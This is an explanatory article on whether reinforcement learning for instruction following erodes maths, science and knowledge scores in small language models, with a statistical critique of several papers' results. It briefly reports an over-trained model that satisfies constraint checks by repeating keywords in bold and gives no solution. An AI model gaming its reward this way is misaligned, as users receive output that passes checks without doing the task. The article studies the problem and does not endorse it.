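# Does reinforcement learning on instructions preserve reasoning ability in small language models?

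## What instruction-following training rewards and how lost ability is measured

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution determined by its parameters. Developers set those parameters in two broad stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the model its grammar, general knowledge and much of its ability to work through a problem. Post-training then adjusts the model for its users, who want it to follow detailed instructions, among other things, such as staying under 200 words, answering in a table or keeping a formal tone. Reinforcement learning suits this aim because a computer can check whether a response follows many of these instructions and score it accordingly.

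That score does not measure ability in mathematics, science or general knowledge. But those abilities depend on the same parameters that the training changes, and further training on one task can erode what a model learned for others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or an "alignment tax" when the new training is meant to make a model behave as people want. Most experiments on this question use small language models, defined here as those with about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

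### From a response to a reward

A prompt might ask for a critique of the sentence "If the law is bad, you should not follow it" and set four conditions: exactly two paragraphs, capital letters throughout, the word "justice" somewhere, and a courteous tone. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a training method called Hindsight Instruction Replay, gives a similar prompt and describes how responses to such requests are scored.

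The first three conditions are hard constraints, which a few lines of code can check by counting the paragraphs, comparing the text with an upper-case copy of itself, and searching for the string "JUSTICE". Tone is a soft constraint that requires judgement, so Zhang and colleagues use a second language model as a judge. The judge receives the prompt, the response and the tone criterion, and answers YES or NO. Under their template, it must answer NO if the response falls even slightly short of the criterion or gives no basis for judging it.

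Each check therefore yields a number $I_i$, which is 1 if the response meets constraint $i$ and 0 if it does not. Two ways of combining the $n$ checks are common, an all-or-nothing reward and an averaged one:

$$R_{\text{all}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} I_i \qquad\qquad R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i$$

Suppose a prompt asks for two paragraphs, all capitals, the word "justice" and a courteous tone, and a response meets every constraint except the keyword. If each constraint scores 1 when met and 0 when missed, the product is 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 and the average is 3/4 = 0.75. With the product as the reward, a weak model may never earn anything on a prompt with many constraints. The average gives credit for partial success but does not show which constraint was missed, since a response that used the keyword and ignored the capitals would also score 0.75.

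Some papers score responses differently. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) adds up the results of the checks, each scaled by its own multiplier and weight. With all multipliers and weights set to 1, the example scores 3. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) averages two pass-or-fail results, one for meeting every hard constraint and one for meeting every soft constraint. The example fails the first and passes the second, so it scores 0.5. A response that broke all three hard constraints but stayed courteous would also score 0.5.

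The literature calls these verifiable rewards because a check computes them, with no need to train a model of human preference first. When the check includes a judge model, the reward is somewhat less reliable than the name suggests. Peng and colleagues tested their combination of code and a judge model on pairs of responses in which one followed its instruction better. It picked the better response in 61.3% of pairs where the worse one broke only hard constraints, and in 48.1% of pairs where the worse one broke only soft constraints. Code can also err. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) describe an email that must end with a fixed postscript. If the model puts the postscript in bold, the formatting adds asterisks, and a plain string comparison marks the instruction as broken.

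A more serious problem is that a response can meet the constraints without doing the task well. None of the four checks measures the quality of the critique. Pyatkin and colleagues show an over-trained model's output on a word problem about the price of potted flowers, where the prompt also required a minimum length, some keywords and a number of highlighted passages. Instead of giving a solution, the model keeps repeating the keywords in bold. Their remedy brings back a preference model. A response that has earned some reward from the checks gains a further 1 if the preference model scores it above a threshold, and loses 0.5 if not.

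### How training uses the reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on fixed example responses that the developer supplies, without using a reward. Each update raises the probability that the model gives to the tokens in those responses. The loss for a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so it falls from 1.39 to 0.69 when the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, and each update makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used RL algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses (64 in the original experiment) and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly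 the update raises or lowers the probability of that response.

Suppose four responses to the prompt about bad laws meet 4, 3, 3 and 2 of its four constraints. Averaging gives rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, which become advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. All-or-nothing scoring gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, which become +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, so the two responses that miss one constraint are now penalized as much as the one that misses two. If no response in the group meets all four constraints, every all-or-nothing reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in scale, so with equal weights, Pyatkin and colleagues' sum trains a model exactly as the average would.

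Responses sampled from a model in its current state are on-policy data. Responses from another model, a human writer or an earlier version of the same model are off-policy. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that writers on preference tuning often also use "on-policy" for text from an earlier checkpoint.

To say how far training has moved a model, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions:

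$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The order of the two distributions matters because the divergence is weighted by the probabilities in the first. For example, a model might start its answer to a question with a calculation half the time before training and 10% of the time afterwards, and otherwise with a bare assertion. The divergence is then 0.37 with the trained model first and 0.51 with the starting model first. If calculations fall to 1%, the figures rise to 0.64 and 1.61. If they disappear, the first figure reaches only 0.69, while the second becomes infinite. Only the version with the starting model first grows without limit as the trained model stops doing something it used to do.

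*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) uses the two directions to contrast SFT with RL. Here $\pi$ is the model under training, viewed as a distribution over responses (a "policy"), and $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy. SFT minimises the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, which is averaged over the example responses, while RL minimises the reverse divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, which is averaged over the model's own responses.

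That equivalence holds for RL with a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$ with reward $r$, the training maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the price. The policy that maximises $J$ takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the starting model obeys a prompt 20% of the time and the reward is 0 or 1, then $\beta = 0.5$ gives an ideal policy that obeys 65% of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$, a value that Chen and colleagues tried, it obeys practically always. In both cases, responses with equal reward keep the relative odds they had under the starting model. Actual training only approximates this ideal.

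In practice, the penalty is calculated for each token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate as $\beta$ times the difference between the log-probabilities that the trained and starting models give the token. If the trained model writes a token with probability 0.6 and the starting model with 0.3, that token adds 0.69$\beta$ to the penalty, or 0.028 when $\beta$ is 0.04. *DeepSeekMath* uses that value of $\beta$, but with a different estimate that cannot fall below zero. Some developers leave the penalty out. Pyatkin and colleagues, for example, set $\beta$ to zero when they trained base models, which have had no earlier post-training.

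### Gain, drop and the benchmarks

Chen and colleagues measure both sides of the bargain with accuracy, the fraction of test items a model gets right. Let $A(\pi, \mathcal{T})$ be the accuracy of model $\pi$ on the trained task $\mathcal{T}$, and let $\mathcal{T}'_1, \dots, \mathcal{T}'_M$ be tasks that nobody trained. The target-task gain and the non-target drop are

$$\Delta_g = A(\pi, \mathcal{T}) - A(\pi_0, \mathcal{T}) \qquad\qquad \Delta_d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[A(\pi_0, \mathcal{T}'_j) - A(\pi, \mathcal{T}'_j)\Big]$$

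A positive drop means forgetting, and a negative drop means improvement. Because the drop is an average, it can hide differences between subjects. For example, a model that falls from 70% to 66% in mathematics and rises from 40% to 42% in science has a drop of one point.

Gains and losses can also offset each other within a single score. A model that answers 20 more questions correctly after training may have gained 40 and lost 20. Gains on untrained tasks, where the starting model was wrong and the trained model is right, are called backward transfer.

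Papers call such tests "out-of-domain", but they use the term in two ways. Pyatkin and colleagues use it for kinds of constraint that the model did not see in training, so their out-of-domain tests still measure instruction following. Zhang and colleagues use it for abilities unrelated to instructions, such as mathematics. From here on, the term has this second meaning.

Two benchmarks measure the trained skill. IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues built, holds 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction that code can check. Its prompt-level score is the share of prompts for which the response meets every instruction, and its instruction-level score is the share of all instructions met. These scores mirror the two rewards. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the first and 83.6% on the second. Each score has a strict and a loose version. The loose one removes asterisks, the first line, the last line,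 or any combination of these, and accepts the response if any variant passes. It therefore passes the bold postscript, but it can also pass a response that exceeded its word limit.

Pyatkin and colleagues wrote IFBench because they found that most models overfit IFEval's 25 types. It has 58 new ones, among them a fixed ratio of statements to questions. They count 300 prompts, Zhang and colleagues 294. (Peng and colleagues' paired responses come from an unrelated benchmark that is also called IFBench.)

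Six more benchmarks cover the abilities that might suffer. How large a change in any of them deserves attention depends on the number of items, and the tool for that is the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. A model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions then has a standard error of

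$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval of about 1.96 standard errors either way. The error is largest at 50% accuracy, the case the table shows.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Items | Standard error at 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Responses that obey 25 types of code-checkable instruction | 541 | 2.1 |
| IFBench | The same, with 58 other types | 300 | 2.9 |
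| MATH-500 | High-school mathematics problems | 500 | 2.2 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems in arithmetic | 1,319 | 1.4 |
| GPQA (main set) | Multiple-choice questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry | 448 | 2.4 |
| MMLU | Four-option questions on 57 academic and professional subjects | 14,042 | 0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options | 12,032 | 0.5 |
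| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | 23 varied reasoning tasks, such as logic puzzles | 6,511 | 0.6 |

### Telling a change from noise

A model that scores 80% on MATH-500 has a standard error of 1.8 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Forgetting is measured as the difference between two scores, each with its own error. If the starting and trained models were tested on different questions, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, here 2.5 points. But they are tested on the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, so Miller recommends working from the paired difference on each question, which accounts for that overlap. If the trained model correctly answers 40 MATH-500 questions that the starting model missed, and misses 20 that the starting model got right, the net change is +4 points with a paired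 standard error of 1.5, which is statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

Published papers rarely report results for each question, but *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that needs only the total scores. Across a very large number of model pairs, with one answer per question, the standard error of the paired difference was close to that of a single model's score. On MATH-500, at around 80% accuracy, a change of less than about 3.5 points could therefore be due to chance. MMLU-Pro has 24 times as many questions, so the threshold there is roughly one point at any accuracy.

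Some of the noise comes from the choice of questions, and some from the model's own randomness, since it may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the noise from the model's randomness. Wang found that on MATH-500 the noise from the choice of questions is typically less than half the size of the noise from randomness. At that ratio, averaging over five runs, as Zhang and colleagues report, would reduce the total noise from 1.8 points to about 1.1 or less, and a change of a little over two points would start to be distinguishable from noise.

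These errors describe one trained model. Wang lists the random seed of the training run as a further source of noise, which evaluating the same finished model again cannot reveal. A developer has to train the model more than once to learn how much of a two-point drop comes from the method and how much from one particular run.

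## Scores that held, rose and fell: the Hindsight Instruction Replay experiment

All-or-nothing scoring gives a response that misses one constraint the same score as a response that misses all of them. Hindsight Instruction Replay (HiR), which Zhang and colleagues published in December 2025, turns some of these failures into successes by changing the instruction. If a response ignored a word limit, HiR deletes the limit from the prompt and rewards the response for meeting the remaining constraints. Zhang and colleagues trained three small models with HiR, then tested them on mathematics, science and general knowledge.

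*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and Strub, 2019) applied a similar idea earlier to simulated agents, training them to carry out written instructions in an environment called BabyAI. When an agent failed, the system replaced the instruction with one that matched what the agent had done. The system first had to learn from past successes how to write such instructions. HiR can skip that step because the checks already show which constraints a response met.

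### From a failed response to a rewarded one

For each prompt, the model samples six responses, and the checks mark every constraint as met or missed. HiR then picks the two failed responses with the highest values of

$$F(y) = F_{\text{div}}(y) + \lambda\,F_{\text{int}}(y)$$

Here $F_{\text{int}}$ is the share of constraints that response $y$ meets. $F_{\text{div}}$ measures diversity as the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, summed over the whole response. Entropy is high where the model spreads its probability over many next tokens. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 2 and grows by 5% each training step, reaching about 23 after 50 steps and 263 after 100. The choice therefore depends mostly on diversity early in training and mostly on the share of constraints met later.

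Take the earlier prompt that asks for a critique in exactly two paragraphs, all in capitals, with the word "justice" and a courteous tone. Suppose that one of the six responses meets all four constraints and the other five fail, with these illustrative entropies:

| Failed response | Constraints missed | Share met | Entropy | Score at the start | Score after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keyword | 0.75 | 60 | 61.5 | 257.3 |
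| B | Capitals | 0.75 | 70 | 71.5 | 267.3 |
| C | Capitals, tone | 0.50 | 95 | 96.0 | 226.5 |
| D | Keyword, tone | 0.50 | 80 | 81.0 | 211.5 |
| E | Capitals, keyword, tone | 0.25 | 110 | 110.5 | 175.8 |

At the start of training, HiR would replay E and C. After 100 steps, it would replay B and A, each of which fails only one constraint.

Response A then gets a new instruction asking for a courteous critique in two paragraphs, all in capitals, with no mention of "justice" in the instruction. A meets these requirements and earns a reward of 1. B gets an instruction without the demand for capitals and also earns 1. The model trains on eight instruction-response pairs: the six original pairs, one with a reward of 1 and five with 0, and the two rewritten pairs. If fewer than two responses fail, the model samples more to make up the number. REINFORCE++, an RL algorithm related to GRPO, updates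 the model.

Response A now appears twice in the training data, with a reward of 0 when the prompt demands the keyword and 1 when it does not. Training makes A less likely under the original instruction and more likely under the shorter one, and the two instructions differ only in the constraint that A missed. Zhang and colleagues show this by sorting the responses into winners $y_w$, losers $y_l$ and replayed failures $y_r$. If $q$ is the original instruction and $q'$ the rewritten one, the objective takes the form

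$$\alpha_1\,\pi(y_w|q) - \beta_1\,\pi(y_l|q) + \alpha_2\,\pi(y_r|q') - \beta_2\,\pi(y_r|q)$$

with all four coefficients positive. Ordinary RL also favours winners over losers. Replay adds the contrast between $q'$ and $q$ for the same response, which ties the failure to a particular constraint, as an averaged reward cannot.

The rewritten pairs are not strictly on-policy, because the model wrote A for a prompt that demanded "justice" and then learns from it as an answer to a prompt that does not. To correct for this mismatch, the update uses a ratio for each token, which is its current probability under the rewritten instruction divided by its probability under the original instruction when it was sampled. A token with probability 0.2 under the original instruction and 0.4 under the rewritten one has a ratio of 2. The algorithm also limits the size of updates by "clipping", which means that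 a rewarded token stops affecting the update once its ratio exceeds a limit a little above 1. Zhang and colleagues found that HiR clips more tokens than plain RL does. Many of the tokens HiR clipped were connecting words, whereas plain RL clipped content words such as "plan" and "benefits".

### The training and its effect on instructions

The training set, HIR-16K, holds 16,969 instructions from public collections. Zhang and colleagues kept only instructions with at least five constraints, and the average is about seven. The instructions contain 76,456 hard constraints and 46,536 soft ones, and the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 judges whether the soft ones are met. The reward does not depend on whether a mathematical or scientific answer is right.

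The three models were Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all already post-trained by their developers. Each model was trained for five passes through the data. The training used a KL penalty with $\beta$ set to 0.0001, 1/400 of the value in *DeepSeekMath*. A token that becomes twice as likely adds 0.00007 to the penalty, so 300 such tokens add about 0.02, against a reward of 1. If the models kept their other abilities, the penalty is unlikely to be the reason.

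HiR raised the scores of all three models on all seven instruction-following benchmarks. On IFEval, Llama-3.2-3B went from 71.2% to 83.6%, Qwen2.5-7B from 72.6% to 81.0%, and Qwen3-4B from 83.4% to 86.3%. On IFBench, the models gained 6.6, 9.6 and 10.6 points in the same order, compared with 2.8, 5.4 and 7.0 points from plain RL with the averaged reward on the same instructions. When Zhang and colleagues chose the two failures to replay at random instead of by score, about half of HiR's advantage over plain RL on IFBench remained. This comparison is rough because it rests on differences of about two points on 294 prompts.

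### Nine scores outside the training

Zhang and colleagues tested each model before and after HiR on three out-of-domain benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the standard error of the starting score, calculated for one answer to each question in the full benchmark.

| Model | Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 47.8 | 49.0 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
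| | GPQA | 30.8 | 29.5 | −1.3 | 2.2 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 34.9 | 37.7 | +2.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| | GPQA | 36.4 | 35.9 | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 56.3 | 56.8 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 86.8 | 88.2 | +1.4 | 1.5 |
| | GPQA | 61.8 | 62.1 | +0.3 | 2.3 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 69.6 | 67.2 | −2.4 | 0.4 |

Zhang and colleagues report no significant drop, only "occasional marginal gains that fall within typical variance". The results on MATH-500 and GPQA are consistent with this, since every change is smaller than one standard error. Even if averaging over five runs cut the standard error on MATH-500 by 40%, as estimated earlier, Qwen3-4B's rise of 1.4 points would be only about one and a half standard errors.

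The scores look more like results from single runs than averages of five. A single run over 500 problems can only score a multiple of 0.2%, and all six MATH-500 scores are multiples of 0.2%. All six GPQA scores likewise match a whole number of correct answers out of 448. Averages of five runs, rounded to one decimal place, would fit both patterns by chance only about once in 2,000 times. The table's single-run errors are therefore probably the right ones to use for these two benchmarks.

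The description "typical variance" does not fit the MMLU-Pro results. The appendix does not mention using a subset of the benchmark's 12,032 questions. If the models answered all of them, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Qwen3-4B's fall of 2.4 points is then 4.0 standard errors, and Llama-3.2-3B's rise of 2.8 points is 4.5. A paired comparison would probably have a smaller standard error, making both changes clearer. The changes would be within the noise only if the sample were much smaller. With 500 questions, the standard error of a single score would be about two points.

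Averaging over the three benchmarks hides both changes. The non-target drop, defined earlier, is −0.9 points (an improvement) for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.2 for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B therefore appears almost unchanged, although it lost 2.4 points on the largest of the three tests.

### Can the before and after scores be compared?

Qwen3-4B's starting score of 69.6% on MMLU-Pro exactly matches the figure its developer, Qwen, published. Qwen2.5-7B's starting scores, 56.3% on MMLU-Pro and 36.4% on GPQA, also match those in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). This may be a coincidence, and Zhang and colleagues list the prompts they used to evaluate the starting models. But if they took some "before" scores from Qwen and measured only the "after" scores themselves, the changes would include the effect of different prompts, sampling settings and limits on answer length.

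Such effects can be much larger than 2.4 points. *Experience is the Best Teacher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving several of the same researchers, reports scores for the same three starting models on the same benchmarks. Qwen3-4B starts at 61.5% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 69.6% in the earlier paper, and at 46.6% on GPQA, compared with 61.8%. Llama-3.2-3B starts at 38.6% on MATH-500, compared with 47.8%. None of these models had yet received the new training, so the gaps of 8 to 15 points must come from how the researchers ran the tests.

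The follow-up is also the closest to a repeat of the HiR experiment. Its training data combine HIR-16K with about 20,000 medical prompts. Its method, HeRL, gives the model a failed response and the criteria that response missed, prompts it for a revision, and trains it on the original attempts and the best revision. The table gives the changes in points, with HiR first and HeRL second.

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
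|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.2 / −2.0 | −1.3 / +2.7 | +2.8 / +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 / +1.6 | −0.5 / −0.2 | +0.5 / −1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.4 / +3.8 | +0.3 / −1.3 | −2.4 / +0.6 |

Five of the nine changes reverse direction. Qwen3-4B's loss on MMLU-Pro becomes a slight gain, while Qwen2.5-7B now loses 1.8 points there, about four standard errors of a single score on the full benchmark. The medical data or the new method may explain some of this, as may chance variation between training runs, which neither paper measures. The individual gains and losses therefore don't reliably predict how instruction training will affect a particular model. The losses are more consistent in being small, with no score falling by more than 2.4 points across 18 comparisons.

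### How much of this is due to replay

To judge HiR on instruction following, Zhang and colleagues trained four other versions of each model on the same instructions. One used SFT on responses from GPT-5, and another used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response in a pair to the other. The other two used plain RL, one with the all-or-nothing reward and one with the averaged reward. The out-of-domain results don't include any of these four versions. Plain RL might have preserved the scores just as well, and SFT might have too, so the experiment gives no basis for crediting replay with the result.

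Results from another paper suggest that replay is not necessary. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with ordinary GRPO on 3,000 prompts, each with one to six constraints that code could check. The share of IFEval prompts on which the model met every constraint rose from 46.8% to 58.5%. Its MMLU score rose from 60.4% to 62.3%, a gain of more than four standard errors, with improvements in the humanities, social sciences and STEM subjects. Its scores on the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a set of school science questions, each changed by only 0.1 points. A second model, Gemma-2-2B, gained 0.2 points on MMLU and lost 0.7 and 0.5 points on the two parts of ARC.

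The two experiments differ in more than replay. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues made one pass through their data instead of five and used a KL coefficient 100 times larger than HiR's. Both choices tend to keep a model near its starting point, but their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times higher. They also tried several changes to GRPO, which made little difference to the Llama models' MMLU scores, all between 62.1% and 62.4%. However, none of these tests required long mathematical working.

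Replay could also do harm, because it trains the model on responses paired with instructions it did not receive when it wrote them. *Experience is the Best Teacher* tests a related mismatch. The model revised its failed drafts with the draft and the missed criteria in the prompt, but then trained on each revision as if it had seen only the original instruction. Six of nine scores fell compared with plain RL, including Qwen3-4B's score on a writing benchmark, which dropped from 83.9% to 66.2%. When the training prompt kept the draft and the criteria, all nine scores rose. These scores cover instruction following, writing and medicine, so they do not measure the effect on mathematics. HiR's mismatch is also probably milder, since it removes a few constraints from the prompt rather than a whole draft. Still, the mismatch complicates using HiR as evidence for the theory that models forget little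 under RL because they train on on-policy data.

### Better grounding in the user's intent

Zhang and colleagues explain the stable scores by saying that HiR moves the model towards "better intent grounding and constraint satisfaction" without damaging its reasoning. A model that reads instructions more closely could plausibly also read mathematics problems more closely. The team examined the trained models in two ways that bear on this idea.

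Zhang and colleagues measured how much each part of a model changed relative to its original size. The largest changes were in the value matrices of the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens as it produces the next one. These changes were spread evenly across the layers. Within a layer, the query and key matrices determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and the value matrices determine what information the token contributes. Large changes in the value matrices therefore point more directly to a change in that information than to a change in how much weight each token gets. Zhang and colleagues take the result as a sign that HiR mainly changes how the model attends to its input, which goes further than the measurement supports.

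The other analysis examines attention directly, on example prompts. One prompt asked for a critique in capitals. After HiR, Llama-3.2-3B gave more attention to the words "capital letters" and to the sentence it had to criticise. Another prompt asked for the pros and cons of working abroad in JSON, a structured data format, with two required keywords. The trained model gave more attention to these constraints and less to the word "me". Both examples fit the proposed explanation for better instruction following, but neither involves mathematics or science. Testing the explanation on mathematics would mean measuring attention on MATH-500 problems before and after training, and checking whether the answers changed where attention shifted.

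The scores give the explanation little support either. If closer reading of instructions carried over to other tasks, the models that gained most on instructions should also improve most on other benchmarks. The MMLU-Pro scores follow that order. Llama-3.2-3B gained most on both IFEval and MMLU-Pro, while Qwen3-4B gained least on IFEval and fell on MMLU-Pro. But GPQA shows the reverse order, and MATH-500 shows neither. With only three models, one of the benchmarks could easily match the expected order by chance.

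Llama-3.2-3B may have gained some or all of its 2.8 points on MMLU-Pro by formatting its answers better. The prompt for GPQA and MMLU-Pro requires a final line consisting of "Answer:" and a letter, which is itself a format constraint. If the scoring program relies on that line, a model that finds the right option but presents it differently gets no credit. Training on format constraints would then raise the score without any change in knowledge or reasoning, and Llama-3.2-3B had the most room to improve because it was the weakest of the three models at following instructions. GPQA scores did not show the same rise, but with a standard error of 2.2 points, a rise of that size could easily have gone undetected. Counting the answers that the program could not read before and after training would show how much of the gain came from format alone.

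## Maths scores that rose after instruction training: the VerIF experiment

Llama-3.2-3B's score on MMLU-Pro rose after Hindsight Instruction Replay, perhaps partly because a program could read its answers more easily. The same explanation may apply to gains that Peng and colleagues reported in June 2025. They trained two models with VerIF, which averages a code check and a judge's verdict. Both models then scored higher on grade-school mathematics, although VerIF does not reward correct answers to mathematics problems.

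### Instructions written backwards from responses

Peng and colleagues built their training set, VerInstruct, from 25,000 prompts and responses in four public collections. They used a large Llama model to describe constraints that each response already met, such as its tone or the point it emphasised. A script added length limits based on the response's length. Because a real response had met every constraint, few of the instructions are impossible to follow. About 22,000 instructions remained after filtering, with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

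Short Python programs check the hard constraints, which make up 22% of the total. QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, judges all of a response's soft constraints in one pass. Peng and colleagues trained with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per prompt, with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. They saved a copy of the model every 20 steps and kept the one with the best IFEval score, which usually came within the first 200 steps. At 32 prompts per step, 200 steps cover 6,400 prompts, less than a third of the data.

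VerIF started with two models that had not gone through RL. Tulu 3 SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, had received only supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a small model to imitate the responses of its much larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. VerIF raised Tulu 3 SFT's IFEval score from 68.4% to 84.5% and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's from 59.9% to 75.6%.

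Peng and colleagues then ran both models on seven general benchmarks, four of which are new here. Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level mathematics problems, and DROP contains questions about a paragraph that require steps such as counting or subtraction. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers a response to a reference model's. In MT-Bench, the last row, a judge model also scores responses, but out of 10.

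| Benchmark | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: before → after | Change | Tulu 3 SFT: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.0 → 90.0 | +3.0 | 78.8 → 83.4 | +4.6 |
| Omni-MATH | 35.0 → 33.6 | −1.4 | 11.4 → 12.4 | +1.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.3 → 54.8 | +0.5 | 36.4 → 36.0 | −0.4 |
| BBH | 21.5 → 32.2 | +10.7 | 67.4 → 67.9 | +0.5 |
| DROP | 74.0 → 75.6 | +1.6 | 58.3 → 59.5 | +1.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 16.6 → 15.5 | −1.1 | 7.9 → 22.0 | +14.1 |
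| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 5.7 → 5.9 | +0.2 | 6.3 → 7.0 | +0.7 |

Across the first five benchmarks, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 2.9 points on average and Tulu 3 SFT gained 1.4. BBH accounted for about three quarters of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average gain.

### How much of the gain could be noise

GSM8K is the only maths benchmark on which both models improved. The gains are 3.2 and 4.1 standard errors of the starting score if Peng and colleagues used all 1,319 questions, but they probably used fewer. They report GSM8K and Omni-MATH scores for seven models, counting the versions before and after training separately, and all 14 scores are multiples of 0.2%. Scores on a 500-question test are always multiples of 0.2%, as in Zhang and colleagues' MATH-500 results. If the tests were much larger, all 14 scores would be multiples of 0.2% only about once in 16,000 times.

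With 500 questions, the standard errors grow to 1.5 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 1.8 for Tulu 3 SFT, so the gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points are only 2.0 and 2.5 standard errors. Chance is still unlikely to explain either gain, but the true gains could be well below the measured ones. On Omni-MATH, the fall and the rise are both smaller than one standard error.

Peng and colleagues tested the models at temperature 0, where a model always writes its most probable next token, to make the scores reproducible. This setting does not remove all the randomness. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 at temperature 0 varied with a standard deviation of 1.04 points across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Processors round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order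 changes the probabilities slightly. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another run. A single different token can change the rest of a solution. The standard error of a single run already includes this variation, so the variation is not a further reason to discount the GSM8K gains.

### Answers the grader can read

The 10.7-point rise on BBH is too large to be noise, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's starting score of 21.5% is suspicious. Many BBH tasks offer only a few options, so guessing would score roughly 25%. Tulu 3 SFT starts at 67.4%, despite being much weaker at mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores 92.8% on MATH and 49.1% on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. Separate measurements on Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* model page put these scores at 93.5% and 52.4%. A model with these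 scores is unlikely to do worse than guessing on logic puzzles, so the scoring program probably failed to find many of its answers.

VerIF could then have raised the score just by changing the format of the model's answers. Suppose that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solves 65% of BBH questions both before and after training, and that the program can read right and wrong answers equally often. If the share of answers it can read rose from 33% to 50%, the score would rise from 21.5% to about 32%.

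The model may also have failed to finish some answers. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for this family of models, even for benchmarking, because other settings can cause endless repetition or incoherent text. Peng and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and removed the model's thinking before grading, so a response that never got past the thinking would have left nothing to grade. VerIF may have taught the model to finish more often, because a response that ran past 4,096 tokens during training would probably have failed its checks. However, the model scored 87.0% on GSM8K and 74.0% on DROP before training, so any such failure must have been much more common on BBH.

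Peng and colleagues test neither possibility. They do not describe how their program extracts answers or report how many responses lacked a readable one. Tulu 3 SFT's results fit the format explanation, since most of its BBH answers were readable from the start and it gained only 0.5 points on that benchmark.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the effect directly on models trained by RL on mathematics. One multiple-choice question asks for a runner's average speed. The starting model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model puts the letter B in a box, mathematical markup that many scoring programs look for. Both are right, but a program that reads only boxes marks the starting model wrong. On 500 science questions, the gain from training was 30.6 points when only boxed answers counted, but 9.8 points when the same responses were also scored for answers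 stated in the text.

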